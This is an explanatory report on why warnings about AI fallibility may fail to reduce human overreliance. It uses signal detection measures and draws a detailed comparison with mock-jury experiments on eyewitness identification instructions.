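# Why warnings about AI fallibility may fail to reduce human overreliance

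## What a warning is supposed to change, and how to measure it

Overreliance on artificial intelligence means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Companies that build AI systems, and organisations that use them, often try to prevent it by telling people that the AI can make mistakes. They may put a disclaimer under a chatbot's answers, display how uncertain the system is about a particular output, or run a training course. Decades earlier, courts tried a similar remedy for eyewitness error. Judges and expert witnesses told jurors that honest people sometimes identify the wrong person, and psychologists ran experiments to see whether jurors who heard this judged witnesses any better. Those experiments faced a problem that research on AI users now shares. A warning can help people pick out the bad evidence or just make them believe everything less, and many ways of measuring its effect cannot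 distinguish between the two.

### Jurors and overseers

A juror who hears a witness confidently identify the defendant, and a radiologist who looks at a scan on which software has marked a bleed, cannot see directly whether the source is right. They have to rely on indirect signs, such as how sure the witness sounds or how plausible the marked region looks, and those signs are only loosely tied to accuracy.

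When jurors get this wrong, innocent people can go to prison. Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, report that in May 2025 the US National Registry of Exonerations, a database of people cleared after conviction, listed a mistaken witness identification in 995 of its 3,676 cases since 1989, or 27%. For exonerations in 2024 alone, the figure was 26%, according to MSUToday (2025), Michigan State University's news service. Neither percentage measures how often witnesses err, because the registry covers only convictions that were later overturned and most exonerations have more than one cause. Official misconduct, for example, was a factor in 71% of the 2024 cases.

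The Telfaire instruction, which warns jurors about eyewitness identifications, comes from a 1972 US case, and New Jersey's more detailed Henderson instruction followed in 2011. The argument for warning jurors is that laypeople believe witnesses too readily. In a survey by Simons and Chabris (2011), 63% of 1,500 members of the public agreed that memory works like a video camera, while none of the experts did. Helm and Chen describe an experiment by Lindsay and colleagues (2000) in which US undergraduates judged identifications by people who had watched a mock crime. The students correctly judged 73% of the true identifications but only 51% of the false ones.

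With an AI system, the juror's counterpart is the person whose job includes catching the system's errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. Its examples include a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer who watches for declining performance over many cases, and a hospital compliance officer who can order retraining. A warning about fallibility is most relevant to the radiologist, who has to accept or reject individual outputs.

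Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Its aim, as Langer, Lazar and Baum quote it, is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". An opinion article from AlgoSoc adds that organisations deploying these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where the AI supports a professional's decision, the overseer will typically be that professional, who also has other work to do. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), calls oversight effective only when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that standard, a warning that makes the overseer uneasy but doesn't improve decisions is ineffective.

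### Two opposite errors

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines overreliance as accepting an AI output that is wrong and underreliance as rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones.

All of these terms describe behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole in it, despite having the expertise to do otherwise. They distinguish overreliance from trust, which is a state of mind. People also rely on systems for other reasons, such as saving time, so a person can distrust an AI and still use its answer. Lower trust in a survey after a warning is therefore not enough by itself to show that overreliance has fallen.

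Underreliance, or rejecting correct AI output, gets less attention, probably because it seldom makes the news. But a patient is no better off when a doctor overrules an AI's correct diagnosis than when the doctor accepts an incorrect one. Gaube and colleagues treat error detection as a less demanding goal than what they call synergy, in which the overseer stops wrong outputs and lets right ones through. Synergy also limits the harm that human intervention can cause.

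A warning that works as intended raises sensitivity, meaning how well a person's decisions separate good outputs from bad. It may instead produce a skepticism effect, where people accept fewer outputs in general, good and bad alike, or it may have no effect.

### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

Signal detection theory measures sensitivity separately from the decision criterion. Suppose every output gives the overseer some impression of how sound it is. Right outputs make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and some wrong outputs look excellent. The overseer accepts every output that looks better than a certain cutoff. Sensitivity, the overseer's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, depends on how far apart the two groups lie. The decision criterion is the position of the cutoff, which is how good an output must look for the overseer to accept it,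 whatever their sensitivity.

Let H be the share of right outputs that the person accepts, and F the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1, and z of 16% is about −1.

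Sensitivity (d′) is zero when a person accepts wrong outputs as readily as right ones. The criterion (c) is negative when the person leans towards accepting outputs and positive when they lean towards rejecting them. The undergraduates in Lindsay's study believed 73% of the true identifications and 49% of the false ones. This gives a d′ of 0.64 and a c of −0.29, which means they could tell true identifications from false ones, though not well, and leaned towards believing them.

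*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the formulas in this form. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reverses them, so that H is the share of errors a person catches. This flips the sign of c, so a negative value means a readiness to object.

The formulas assume that both groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. If they don't, a shift in the cutoff alone can look like a small change in d′. The formulas also don't work when someone catches every error or none, because z of 0 or 1 is infinite. Peh and colleagues handle this with a standard correction that adds half a case to each count. They also advise estimating sensitivity over several tasks, since one task usually contains few errors.

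### A worked example

In this example, one overseer reviews 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The table shows the results before any warning, after a warning that produces a skepticism effect, and after a warning that raises sensitivity.

| | Before | Skepticism effect | Higher sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 76 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 14 | 8 | 8 |
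| H | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| F | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| d′ | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.90 |
| c | −1.08 | −0.29 | −0.70 |
| Cases of underreliance | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Cases of overreliance | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Total errors | 18 | 24 | 12 |

In the middle column, the criterion has shifted but sensitivity is essentially unchanged (the drop from 1.12 to 1.09 comes from using whole numbers of outputs). After the warning, overreliance falls by 6 cases and underreliance rises by 12, so total errors increase from 18 to 24. An overseer who accepted all 100 outputs unread would have made only 20 errors.

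That count treats both errors as equally bad, but often one is worse. The warning adds twelve rejections of right outputs and prevents six acceptances of wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if accepting a wrong output is more than twice as bad as rejecting a right one. Missing a haemorrhage may well be more than twice as bad as taking an unnecessary second look. In criminal trials the ratio is traditionally much higher. Blackstone put it at ten to one when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A skepticism effect that would be a nuisance in an office could therefore be welcome in a court.

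The break-even point also depends on how good the AI is. The warning in the example takes 15 percentage points off H and 30 off F. If a share p of the outputs is right, it breaks even when a wrong acceptance costs

$$\frac{0.15\,p}{0.30\,(1-p)} = \frac{p}{2(1-p)}$$

times as much as a wrong rejection. With p at 80% that is 2. With an AI that is right half the time it is 0.5, and with one that is right 95% of the time it is 9.5. So the same general loss of trust becomes harder to justify as systems improve, unless the errors that remain are much more harmful.

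There is a best place for the cutoff, and Peh and colleagues give the formula for it. Leaving out any reward for correct decisions, and put in terms of accepting outputs, it comes to

$$\beta^{*} = \frac{\Pr(\text{wrong})}{\Pr(\text{right})} \times \frac{\text{cost of accepting a wrong output}}{\text{cost of rejecting a right one}}$$

β is a likelihood ratio, the probability of an impression if the output is right divided by its probability if the output is wrong. The overseer should accept whenever this ratio is above β\*. If 80 of 100 outputs are right and both kinds of error are equally bad, β\* is 0.25, so the overseer should accept even some outputs that look somewhat more like a typical wrong one than a typical right one. In the model, the ratio at a person's cutoff is e^(c × d′). It is about 0.30 for the unwarned overseer, which is close to the best value, and about 0.72 for the skeptical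 overseer, which would be best if a wrong acceptance were 2.9 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

Peh and colleagues therefore define overreliance more narrowly, as accepting outputs by a criterion too lenient for the stakes. On that view, the unwarned overseer who accepts 14 wrong outputs may not be overrelying, but may only have a limited ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Most experiments count the wrong outputs people accept, which is simpler, but that count should not be treated as a target to drive to zero, because with sensitivity fixed, an overseer could reach zero only by rejecting nearly everything.

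### Why a study needs right advice as well as wrong

Both warnings in the table cut the number of wrong outputs accepted from 14 to 8. An experimenter who showed participants only the 20 wrong outputs would see acceptance fall from 70% to 40% with either warning, and might report that the two worked equally well. The warnings differ only in their effect on the 80 right outputs, which such a study leaves out. Peh and colleagues similarly argue that a test of people that scores only caught errors rewards suspicion. They recommend including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and marking candidates down for changing them. A mock trial whose only witness had a poor view of the culprit has the same flaw, because fewer guilty verdicts could mean that jurors got better at recognizing weak testimony or just that they became more skeptical of all testimony.

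A study that includes some right outputs should still report H and F separately, because a warning's effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an experimenter plants errors in half the outputs to have enough of them to count. With the H and F in the table's first two columns, the warning that produced only skepticism then reduces users' mistakes from 37.5 to 30 per 100 outputs. In a workplace where the AI is right 80% of the time, the same warning raises users' mistakes by a third.

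These measures also depend on which decisions are counted. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, and counted only cases where a person's own judgment disagreed with the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of these cases when it was correct and 20% when it was incorrect. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, meaning that people were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and tended to keep their own answers.

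But disagreements were only about a third of all cases. If agreeing with the AI from the start counts as accepting its output, the same figures imply that people accepted roughly 82% of the right outputs and 55% of the wrong ones, which puts c near −0.5. The same people therefore look too strict when only disagreements are counted and rather lenient when all cases are. Both counts are valid, since the first isolates the influence of the advice and the second shows how many wrong outputs people accept. But values of c from the two kinds of study can't be compared with each other.

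All of this assumes that each output is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can be partially correct or a matter of opinion. For such answers, a researcher has to score each claim separately or score only the final decision, and the choice can change H and F.

### From doubt to decision

H and F describe where a person ended up. They don't show how, and a warning has several places to fail along the way. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate steps that other researchers often run together:

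1. The person doubts the output, recognising that it may be inaccurate or need checking.
2. The person checks it against some other source.
3. The check succeeds, in that it reveals the error if there is one.
4. The person changes the decision accordingly.

Blanchard and colleagues call the first step skepticism, but "doubt" is the safer word. The first step is a state of mind that may never affect a decision, while the skepticism effect is a pattern in decisions.

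Each step can happen without the next. A lawyer may suspect a citation and file it anyway because the deadline is in ten minutes. Another may look it up in a summary that repeats the mistake, and come away more confident. A third may find that the case does not exist and still leave the argument that rested on it in the brief. A disclaimer acts on the first step, suspicion. Unless the user also checks the output, finds the error and corrects the work that relied on it, the error remains, as it would have without the disclaimer.

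Blanchard and colleagues note that users may also reject an answer without verifying any specific error in it. This is one way a skepticism effect can arise. Doubt from a general warning applies equally to right and wrong outputs, so someone who acts on it without checking will reject both. A successful check adds information about the particular output. An overseer can sometimes recognise from expertise that an answer is wrong without checking it, but then the warning has to make them use knowledge they already had.

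Few experiments measure skepticism, verification and reliance together. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, all examine reliance, six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. When a warning fails in a study that doesn't measure all three, it is usually impossible to tell whether people never doubted the output, doubted it but didn't check it, or checked it and found no error.

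### Weight of advice

Some decisions are numbers, such as a price, a probability or a length of sentence, and then a person can move part of the way towards the AI's answer. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice. The person gives an estimate, sees the advice and gives a final estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

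Suppose an adjuster values a damaged car at 4,000 dollars, the AI suggests 6,000, and the adjuster settles on 4,500. The adjuster has moved 500 of the 2,000 dollars toward the AI's figure, so the weight is 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it outright gives 1. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, so the measure excludes those cases, much as Berger and colleagues' rates exclude agreements.

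The measure comes from the judge-advisor setup, in which one party advises and the other decides. Raees and Papangelis describe its use with AI as the advisor, and 20 of the 22 experiments in their review had people decide in more than one step. People who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to take advice than people who see the advice first, so these weights could understate how far people follow an AI in ordinary use.

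A fall in the average weight of advice after a warning is ambiguous in the same way as a fall in acceptance. If the weight drops from 0.6 to 0.4 for accurate and inaccurate advice alike, people have become more skeptical. If it drops only for inaccurate advice, they have become better at distinguishing the two. An experiment can show this improvement only if it includes both kinds of advice and reports a weight for each.

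## Experiments with judges' instructions to mock jurors

### What judges tell jurors

In a cautionary instruction, a judge tells jurors to treat a kind of evidence with care. For eyewitnesses, American judges most often use the Telfaire instruction, according to *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, endorsed it in 1972. The judge reminds jurors that the prosecution must prove identity beyond reasonable doubt, and that an identification is only the witness's belief or impression. The judge then tells them to consider whether the witness had a good enough chance to see the offender, given the time available, the distance, the lighting and any earlier acquaintance. They are also told to consider whether the later identification came from the witness's own memory, given the strength of the identification, how the police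 presented the suspect and how much time had passed.

The court hoped the instruction would draw jurors' attention to features of the crime that affect a witness's accuracy. In *Mistaken identification*, Cutler and Penrod (1995) gave several reasons to expect it to have little effect. The instruction lists factors without explaining how, or how much, each one affects memory. It leaves out others that psychologists had studied, such as disguises, visible weapons and the difficulty of recognising someone of another race. It also lists the strength of the identification as a factor to weigh, which may lead jurors to rely even more on a witness's confidence than they already do.

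In *State v. Henderson* (2011), the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a fuller jury instruction on eyewitness identification, and the state's judiciary released the text in July 2012. Trenary (2013) explains that courts had been using a 1970s test to decide which identifications a jury could hear, and that the test did not reflect most of what researchers had since learned. Researchers divide the causes of error into system variables, which officials control (such as how police run a lineup), and estimator variables, which relate to the witness, the culprit or the event (such as stress, lighting or a weapon).

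Under the Henderson instruction, the judge tells jurors that memory is not like a video recording and that an honest, confident witness may be mistaken. The judge also explains whether each factor makes an identification more or less reliable, which a judge reading the Telfaire instruction does not. For example, jurors hear that high stress makes an identification less reliable and that a lineup should contain at least six people.

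Stuart Rabner, New Jersey's chief justice, said that the instructions were meant to reduce wrongful convictions and help jurors reach informed decisions. The court also suggested that they would reduce the need for expert witnesses (Jones, Bergold and colleagues, 2017, *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony*). Barry Scheck of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, predicted that the instructions would "revolutionize the way that juries scrutinize identification evidence".

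Psychologists test such instructions on mock jurors, research participants who give a verdict on a simulated trial. Typically, some jurors see a strong eyewitness identification and others a weak one, and half of each group hears the instruction. If the instruction reduces convictions equally in both groups, it has increased skepticism, whereas if it widens the gap in conviction rates between strong and weak identifications, it has increased sensitivity. Statisticians call a change in this gap an interaction. Nobody is really guilty in a scripted trial, so "strong" means only that the witness identified the defendant under conditions that research links to accuracy.

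### Telfaire in mock trials

In an early experiment from 1985, which Cutler and Penrod describe, Katzev and Wishart showed a 40-minute burglary trial to 108 students in 30 juries. Before deliberating, 28% of jurors who had heard only standard instructions favoured conviction, compared with 20% when the judge also summarised the evidence and 12% when the judge added a commentary on eyewitness research. The commentary made jurors more skeptical, but every jury saw the same witness, so the experiment could not test whether it also made them better at telling reliable testimony from unreliable.

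In Edith Greene's first experiment, published in 1988, 127 undergraduates watched a 90-minute video of an assault trial in which a barmaid identified the defendant as the customer who had thrown a bottle at someone. Greene varied how well the barmaid had seen him. In the strong version, he had been sitting near her, directly under a light. In the weak version, he had been farther away in a dim part of the bar, and something partly blocked her view. Half the students heard the Telfaire instruction, which cautions jurors about eyewitness identification, and all of them deliberated for 30 minutes with a written copy of the judge's instructions. Among those who reached a verdict, the Telfaire instruction cut convictions from 42% to 6.5% when the evidence was strong. When the evidence was weak, 3% convicted with or without the instruction.

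The Telfaire instruction shrank the gap in conviction rates between strong and weak evidence from 39 percentage points to about 4. It may have made the students worse at telling a good view from a bad one, but equal skepticism towards both witnesses would have given almost the same results. The instruction cut the odds of conviction on strong evidence roughly tenfold. The same cut on weak evidence would have lowered the conviction rate only from 3% to 0.3%, which is the difference between one conviction and none in a group of about 32 students. This floor effect could hide a fall in belief in the witness with the bad view.

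For her second experiment, Greene rewrote the instruction in plain language and added research findings on stress, confidence and lineups. Her 139 participants had come to a courthouse in King County, Washington, for jury duty. After deliberation, about 35% convicted on strong evidence and nobody convicted on weak evidence, with or without the original Telfaire instruction. With the rewritten instruction, nobody convicted on strong or weak evidence.

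Convictions were at the floor again, but jurors could also report a hung jury, so the acquittals add some information. Without an eyewitness instruction, 42% of jurors acquitted on weak evidence and 22% on strong evidence. With the rewritten instruction, the rates were 73% and 75%. Jurors who heard the instruction therefore no longer acquitted more often when the evidence was weak, and a floor in convictions doesn't explain this. But Greene had only a little over 20 jurors for each combination of evidence and instruction, and they had influenced one another in deliberation, so the change could be partly chance.

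Greene also asked judges about the two texts, and 89 completed her questionnaire. Of those who evaluated the rewritten version, 62.5% expected it to be very or extremely effective at conveying the legal concepts, compared with 23.4% for the original. But 61% thought the rewritten version was strongly biased towards the defence. Both opinions seem right, since jurors who heard that version scored better on a test of what affects eyewitness accuracy and became much less willing to convict.

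Cutler, Dexter and Penrod (1990) found no effect from Telfaire. They showed 144 students a filmed robbery trial. In the poor conditions, the robber wore a hat and brandished a handgun, and the witness identified him two weeks later. In the good conditions, he wore no disguise and hid the gun, and the witness identified him after two days. The conviction rate was 50% with Telfaire and 57% without any eyewitness instruction, a difference that chance could easily produce. Students who heard Telfaire rated the defendant as slightly more likely to be guilty. The warning didn't lower the conviction rate on poor evidence, although about half of the students convicted, which left plenty of room for a drop.

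Zemba and Geiselman (1993) used the same video with 200 undergraduates. Without an instruction, 50% convicted under good conditions and 28% under poor ones. When the judge read Telfaire at the end of the trial, the rates were 28% and 26%. When the judge read it before the eyewitness testified and again at the end, they were 56% and 53%. Repeating the warning seems to have made students more willing to convict, and neither timing helped them distinguish good conditions from poor ones. The gap in conviction rates between good and poor conditions was smaller with the instruction, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

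The same two researchers and Ramirez reported two experiments in a 1996 paper. In the first, the Telfaire instruction lowered convictions whether witnessing conditions were good or poor. In the second, a rewritten instruction had little more effect on verdicts than the original, although students remembered its contents better and knew slightly more about eyewitnesses afterwards.

### The Henderson instruction

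New Jersey's Henderson instruction explains much more than Telfaire does, so it was a better test of whether jurors can learn from a judge. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, recruited 335 people online to watch a murder trial of about 35 minutes that depended on one eyewitness. In the version with a weak identification, the lineup had faults the instruction describes. The officer running it knew who the suspect was, asked leading questions, showed only five photographs and confirmed the witness's choice. In the strong version, the officer didn't know who the suspect was, told the witness that the culprit might not be there and showed eight photographs. The comparison group heard a short, general instruction from Florida.

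With Florida's instruction, 23% of mock jurors convicted on the weak identification and 26% on the strong one. With the Henderson instruction, the rates were 9% and 12%. Henderson more than halved the odds of conviction, but the gap between the weak and strong identifications stayed at 3 points. In signal detection terms, jurors' sensitivity to the strength of the identification (d′) stayed between 0.1 and 0.2, while their reluctance to convict (c) rose from about 0.7 to 1.3. The table lists this result with those from the Telfaire experiments that allow the same comparison.

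| Experiment | Instruction tested | Convictions without it: weak / strong evidence | Convictions with it: weak / strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greene, first experiment | Telfaire | 3% / 42% | 3% / 6.5% |
| Greene, second experiment | Telfaire | 0% / 35% | 0% / 35% |
| Greene, second experiment | Rewritten Telfaire | 0% / 35% | 0% / 0% |
| Zemba and Geiselman | Telfaire at the end | 28% / 50% | 26% / 28% |
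| Zemba and Geiselman | Telfaire twice | 28% / 50% | 53% / 56% |
| Papailiou and colleagues | Henderson | 23% / 26% | 9% / 12% |

A court might still want the Henderson result. Suppose the strong identification stood for guilty defendants and the weak one for innocent defendants. Both conviction rates fell by 14 points, so the number of guilty people acquitted for each innocent person saved equals the ratio of guilty to innocent defendants. By Blackstone's ratio of ten to one, the warning is worthwhile if at least one defendant in eleven is innocent.

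Papailiou and colleagues point out that the length of the instructions alone could have caused the drop. The judge took about 15 minutes to read the Henderson version and 5 to read the Florida one, and 10 more minutes about unreliable witnesses is a large addition to such a short trial. In a 25-hour trial, 15 minutes would be 1% of what jurors heard, and the effect could be much weaker.

Later experiments found weaker effects. Dillon, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Henderson Instructions*, showed 468 jury-eligible adults an attempted rape trial and varied the police procedure and the conditions of the crime. The instruction made people more doubtful of the identification in general but didn't change their verdicts. One group of instructed jurors was more discerning in one respect. They rated the weapon as more damaging to accuracy than uninstructed jurors did when witnessing conditions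 were poor, but not when they were good. The researchers suspected this was a chance finding because they had run many tests.

Bergold, Jones and Penrod found a similar gap between judgment and verdict in a study of showups, in which police present a witness with a single suspect. Mock jurors recognised that the procedure was unreliable, but their verdicts did not reflect this. They reached doubt, the first step in the sequence that Blanchard and colleagues describe for AI users, without changing their decisions.

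In 2017, Jones and colleagues assigned 452 people to 20 versions of a filmed trial. No version of the instruction affected verdicts, whereas expert testimony lowered convictions across conditions. Even without help, jurors convicted more often when the police had run the identification well, apparently because they found the witness more credible. They didn't consider how well the witness had been able to see the culprit, and the instructions didn't change that.

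All of these trials changed several things about the witness at once. In 2020, Jones, Bergold and Penrod tested eight factors one at a time in two experiments and found that none affected jurors' decisions, with or without instructions. The instructions helped only when the researchers combined factors to make an identification extremely good or extremely poor. This sensitivity effect is limited, since real identifications often have some factors in their favour and some against.

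*Eyewitnesses in the courtroom* (Bergold, Jones and colleagues, 2021) tested the Henderson instruction with 79 juries of five to nine people, who watched an attempted rape trial and deliberated. The instruction changed neither the individual jurors' verdicts nor the juries' verdicts. Juries again convicted more often when the police procedure was sound, with or without the instruction. But they also convicted more often when the conditions of the crime were poor, such as when a weapon was present. Jurors had noticed these problems, since they discussed them more when the conditions were poor.

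Some jurors may not take in an instruction. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* reports an experiment in which a judge warned mock jurors about misinformation. A quarter of them said they did not remember hearing the warning, and only 6.5% mentioned it when they summarised the judge's instructions.

Pennekamp and Rubínová (2025), in *Effects of Jury Warnings on Perceptions of Eyewitness Credibility and Defendant Guilt*, tested warnings about eyewitness confidence. Participants read about a witness who viewed three lineups and described their confidence in words after each one. Participants then received a nonspecific warning, a warning about how confidence relates to accuracy, or a warning that also explained how differently people interpret verbal expressions of confidence. The type of warning made no difference to how credible participants found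 the witness or how likely they thought the defendant was to be guilty. Participants also failed to distinguish low confidence from medium. Since everyone received some kind of warning, the study did not test whether a nonspecific warning is better than none.

### Leverick's rebuttal

By the 2010s, many legal scholars had concluded that instructions don't work. In 2016, Leverick argued in *Jury Instructions on Eyewitness Identification Evidence* that these scholars had misread the experiments.

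Leverick's most serious objection is that the evidence the experimenters called strong probably left reasonable doubt. Greene's barmaid had not seen anyone throw the bottle. She said only that the defendant "might have done so", and the prosecution had no other evidence against him. In the second experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, the witness in the good conditions had seen a burglar in her house for about 20 seconds, and a friend of the defendant testified that they had been fixing his plumbing together at the time. In Katzev and Wishart's experiment, 27 of the 30 juries acquitted. If jurors should have acquitted in all of these cases, the instruction may have led them to the right verdict, and it is unfair to call the result a skepticism effect.

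Leverick also objects that most of the experiments tested the Telfaire instruction, which is vague, so they don show that a clear instruction would fail. When Greene and Ramirez rewrote the text, jurors learned more from it. Most of the participants were also students, and many never deliberated. In a group, jurors may correct one another's misunderstandings, and someone who wants to ignore the judge has to defend that choice to the others. Greene's jurors did deliberate, but for only half an hour, and then they voted individually.

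Leverick found more encouraging evidence in studies of warnings about other kinds of testimony. Paterson and colleagues gave 80 students the transcript of a dangerous driving trial. One witness had mentioned the defendant's phone only after talking to another witness, who had mentioned it from the start. A specific warning about such conversations made students less likely to believe the witness who added the phone later, but didn't change their belief in the other. Bollingmo and colleagues warned students that a rape complainant's emotional display is a poor guide to truthfulness, and the students gave less weight to nonverbal cues. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues had a judge explain how children remember and react to sexual abuse. Mock jurors knew more afterwards and were more likely to convict.

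Of these experiments, only the one by Paterson and colleagues shows sensitivity, and even there, views of the defendant's guilt didn't change. The students in Bollingmo's study found the complainant more credible, and Goodman-Delahunty's mock jurors convicted more. Both results may well be improvements, but each is a shift in one direction, and neither shows people separating good testimony from bad. Leverick is right that the early experiments are inconclusive, but flaws in experiments that found no benefit don't justify the further claim that instructions are effective.

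Vagueness can't fully explain the later results, because the Henderson text is detailed and explains the direction of each effect. Lack of deliberation can't either, because the juries that Bergold and colleagues studied deliberated and the instruction still didn't help them.

The objection about weak cases still partly holds. Without the Henderson instruction, only 26% of the jurors in the 2015 experiment convicted on the strong identification, and a juror could find that witness more believable than the weak one and still have a reasonable doubt about both. Ratings are less prone to this problem. Papailiou and colleagues asked jurors to rate, on a six-point scale, how much the eyewitness had influenced their verdict. With the instruction, the average fell from 4.43 to 4.12 for the strong identification and from 4.40 to 4.15 for the weak one. These similar drops also suggest general skepticism,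 although a juror who acquits because the witness was unconvincing could also say that the witness influenced the verdict.

### Experiments with real witnesses

A few researchers use real identifications instead of scripted evidence. They stage or film a crime, ask people who watched it to pick out the culprit, and show those identifications to mock jurors. The researchers know which witnesses are right. Jurors only have to say whether they believe a witness, so the reasonable-doubt standard doesn't push their answers so low that instructions have little room to lower them further.

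In a 2009 study by Martire and Kemp, mock jurors judged 63.6% of witnesses correctly, and a judge's instruction made no significant difference to their accuracy. Leverick objects that all the witnesses had seen the crime under the same conditions, so jurors had little to apply the instruction to except the witnesses' confidence and demeanour.

In Skalon and Beaudry (2020), *The effectiveness of judicial instructions on eyewitness evidence*, each of 232 participants watched a video of one of 16 real witnesses making an identification and testifying. The researchers varied how suggestive the identification procedure was. When it was not suggestive, participants believed accurate witnesses more than inaccurate ones. Suggestive procedures weakened this ability to tell them apart. Instructions from the Australian state of Victoria didn't restore it, and under suggestive procedures they made participants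 more willing to believe the witness. Skalon and Beaudry tested for the absence of a benefit with a Bayesian analysis, which can measure evidence for no effect rather than only fail to find one.

Helm and Chen's experiment comes closest to testing a general disclaimer. Each participant judged two true and two false identifications. Some first read a traditional warning, which included the sentence "A witness who is convincing may be wrong." Others read that witnesses are right, on average, about 65% of the time when their confidence is low, 75% when it is moderate and 95% when it is high. Helm and Chen found no evidence that either text worked.

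These results are a better reply to Leverick than another mock trial could be. People can sometimes tell accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones. Instructions could in principle improve that ability, but so far they haven't.

### What the samples could have missed

A sensitivity effect is harder to detect than a skepticism effect because it is a difference between two differences. With four groups of equal size and similar variability, its standard error is twice that of the instruction's overall effect, so a researcher needs four times as many participants to detect a sensitivity effect as to detect a skepticism effect of the same size.

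For conviction rates p in groups of size n, the standard error of the change in the gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}}$$

In the experiment by Papailiou and colleagues, the gap between conviction rates on strong and weak evidence did not change. But each group had only 80 to 88 people, so the standard error of that change is about 8 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about −16 to +16 points. If the Henderson instruction really cut convictions on weak evidence from 23% to 13% and left them at 26% on strong evidence, it would be valuable, but an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect that effect. The experiment is more informative about whether the instruction reduces convictions on strong evidence. Those fell by 14 points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 26, which is hard to reconcile with no effect.

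Dillon and colleagues calculated that they needed 476 people for an 80% chance of detecting a small-to-medium sensitivity effect, and they had 468, so their result deserves more weight than most. The 2017 experiment by Jones and colleagues had 452 people, or about 23 per version of the trial, although comparisons that pool several versions have more. The 79 juries are the weakest evidence on this point. If they were split into four equal groups with conviction rates near 50%, the interval around the estimated effect would extend more than 40 points on either side. The finding that deliberation doesn't make the Henderson instruction work is therefore tentative.

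Any one of these experiments could have missed a modest benefit. They are less likely to have all missed a large one, especially since the real-witness studies used a different method and didn't find one either.

### Rewritten instructions

A few researchers have found that changing the judge's instructions increased mock jurors' sensitivity. In *Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification* (Jones and Penrod, 2018), jury-eligible members of the public read a trial transcript. Those given a modified Henderson instruction were more sensitive to the conditions of the crime than those given no eyewitness instruction. The original Henderson instruction had no effect.

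*Sensitizing Jurors to Factors Influencing the Accuracy of Eyewitness Identification* (Jones, 2015) describes the changes, which borrow from a teaching aid called I-I-Eye. The revised instructions were shorter, prompted jurors to think about how each factor affects accuracy, and were general instead of tailored to the case. The gain appeared whether jurors evaluated the evidence before or after choosing a verdict. In *Eyewitness Identification Jury Instructions* (Berman, 2015), mock jurors were most sensitive when they heard about all the eyewitness factors and evaluated the evidence before the verdict. The two dissertations, both from the same laboratory, leave it unclear how much the order matters.

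Phillips, in *The National Institute of Justice guide for eyewitness identification*, tested a more specific intervention, in which the judge or an expert told jurors about the federal guide to collecting eyewitness evidence. Jurors who learned about the guide convicted defendants who were probably guilty, and acquitted those who were probably innocent, more often than uninformed jurors did. Phillips cautioned that a judge's explanation might not work as well in a longer, more detailed trial.

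## Experiments with expert witnesses, teaching aids and short reasoned instructions

Unlike a judge who reads out instructions, an expert witness can explain the research at length, apply it to the crime in question and answer a lawyer's objections. The Iowa Supreme Court has noted that many courts let criminal defendants call experts to educate jurors about eyewitness error. According to Criminal Legal News' *Iowa Supreme Court Announces Framework for Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, the court held that Iowa's trial judges should ordinarily admit general testimony about the psychology of identification.

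Psychologists have tested the effect of expert witnesses on mock jurors since at least 1980. They have also tried slide presentations and short instructions that give jurors a reason along with a directive. A few of these methods raised jurors' sensitivity, which judges' instructions have seldom done.

### The defence expert of 1989

The best-known result in favour of experts comes from Cutler, Penrod and Dexter. *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking* (Penrod and Cutler, 1989) describes it and the work that led up to it. In that earlier work, mock jurors watched a filmed robbery trial and remembered the circumstances of the crime very well, but mostly ignored them when they reached a verdict. They were swayed by the witness's confidence instead: 51% convicted when she said she was 100% confident, compared with 37% when she said 80%.

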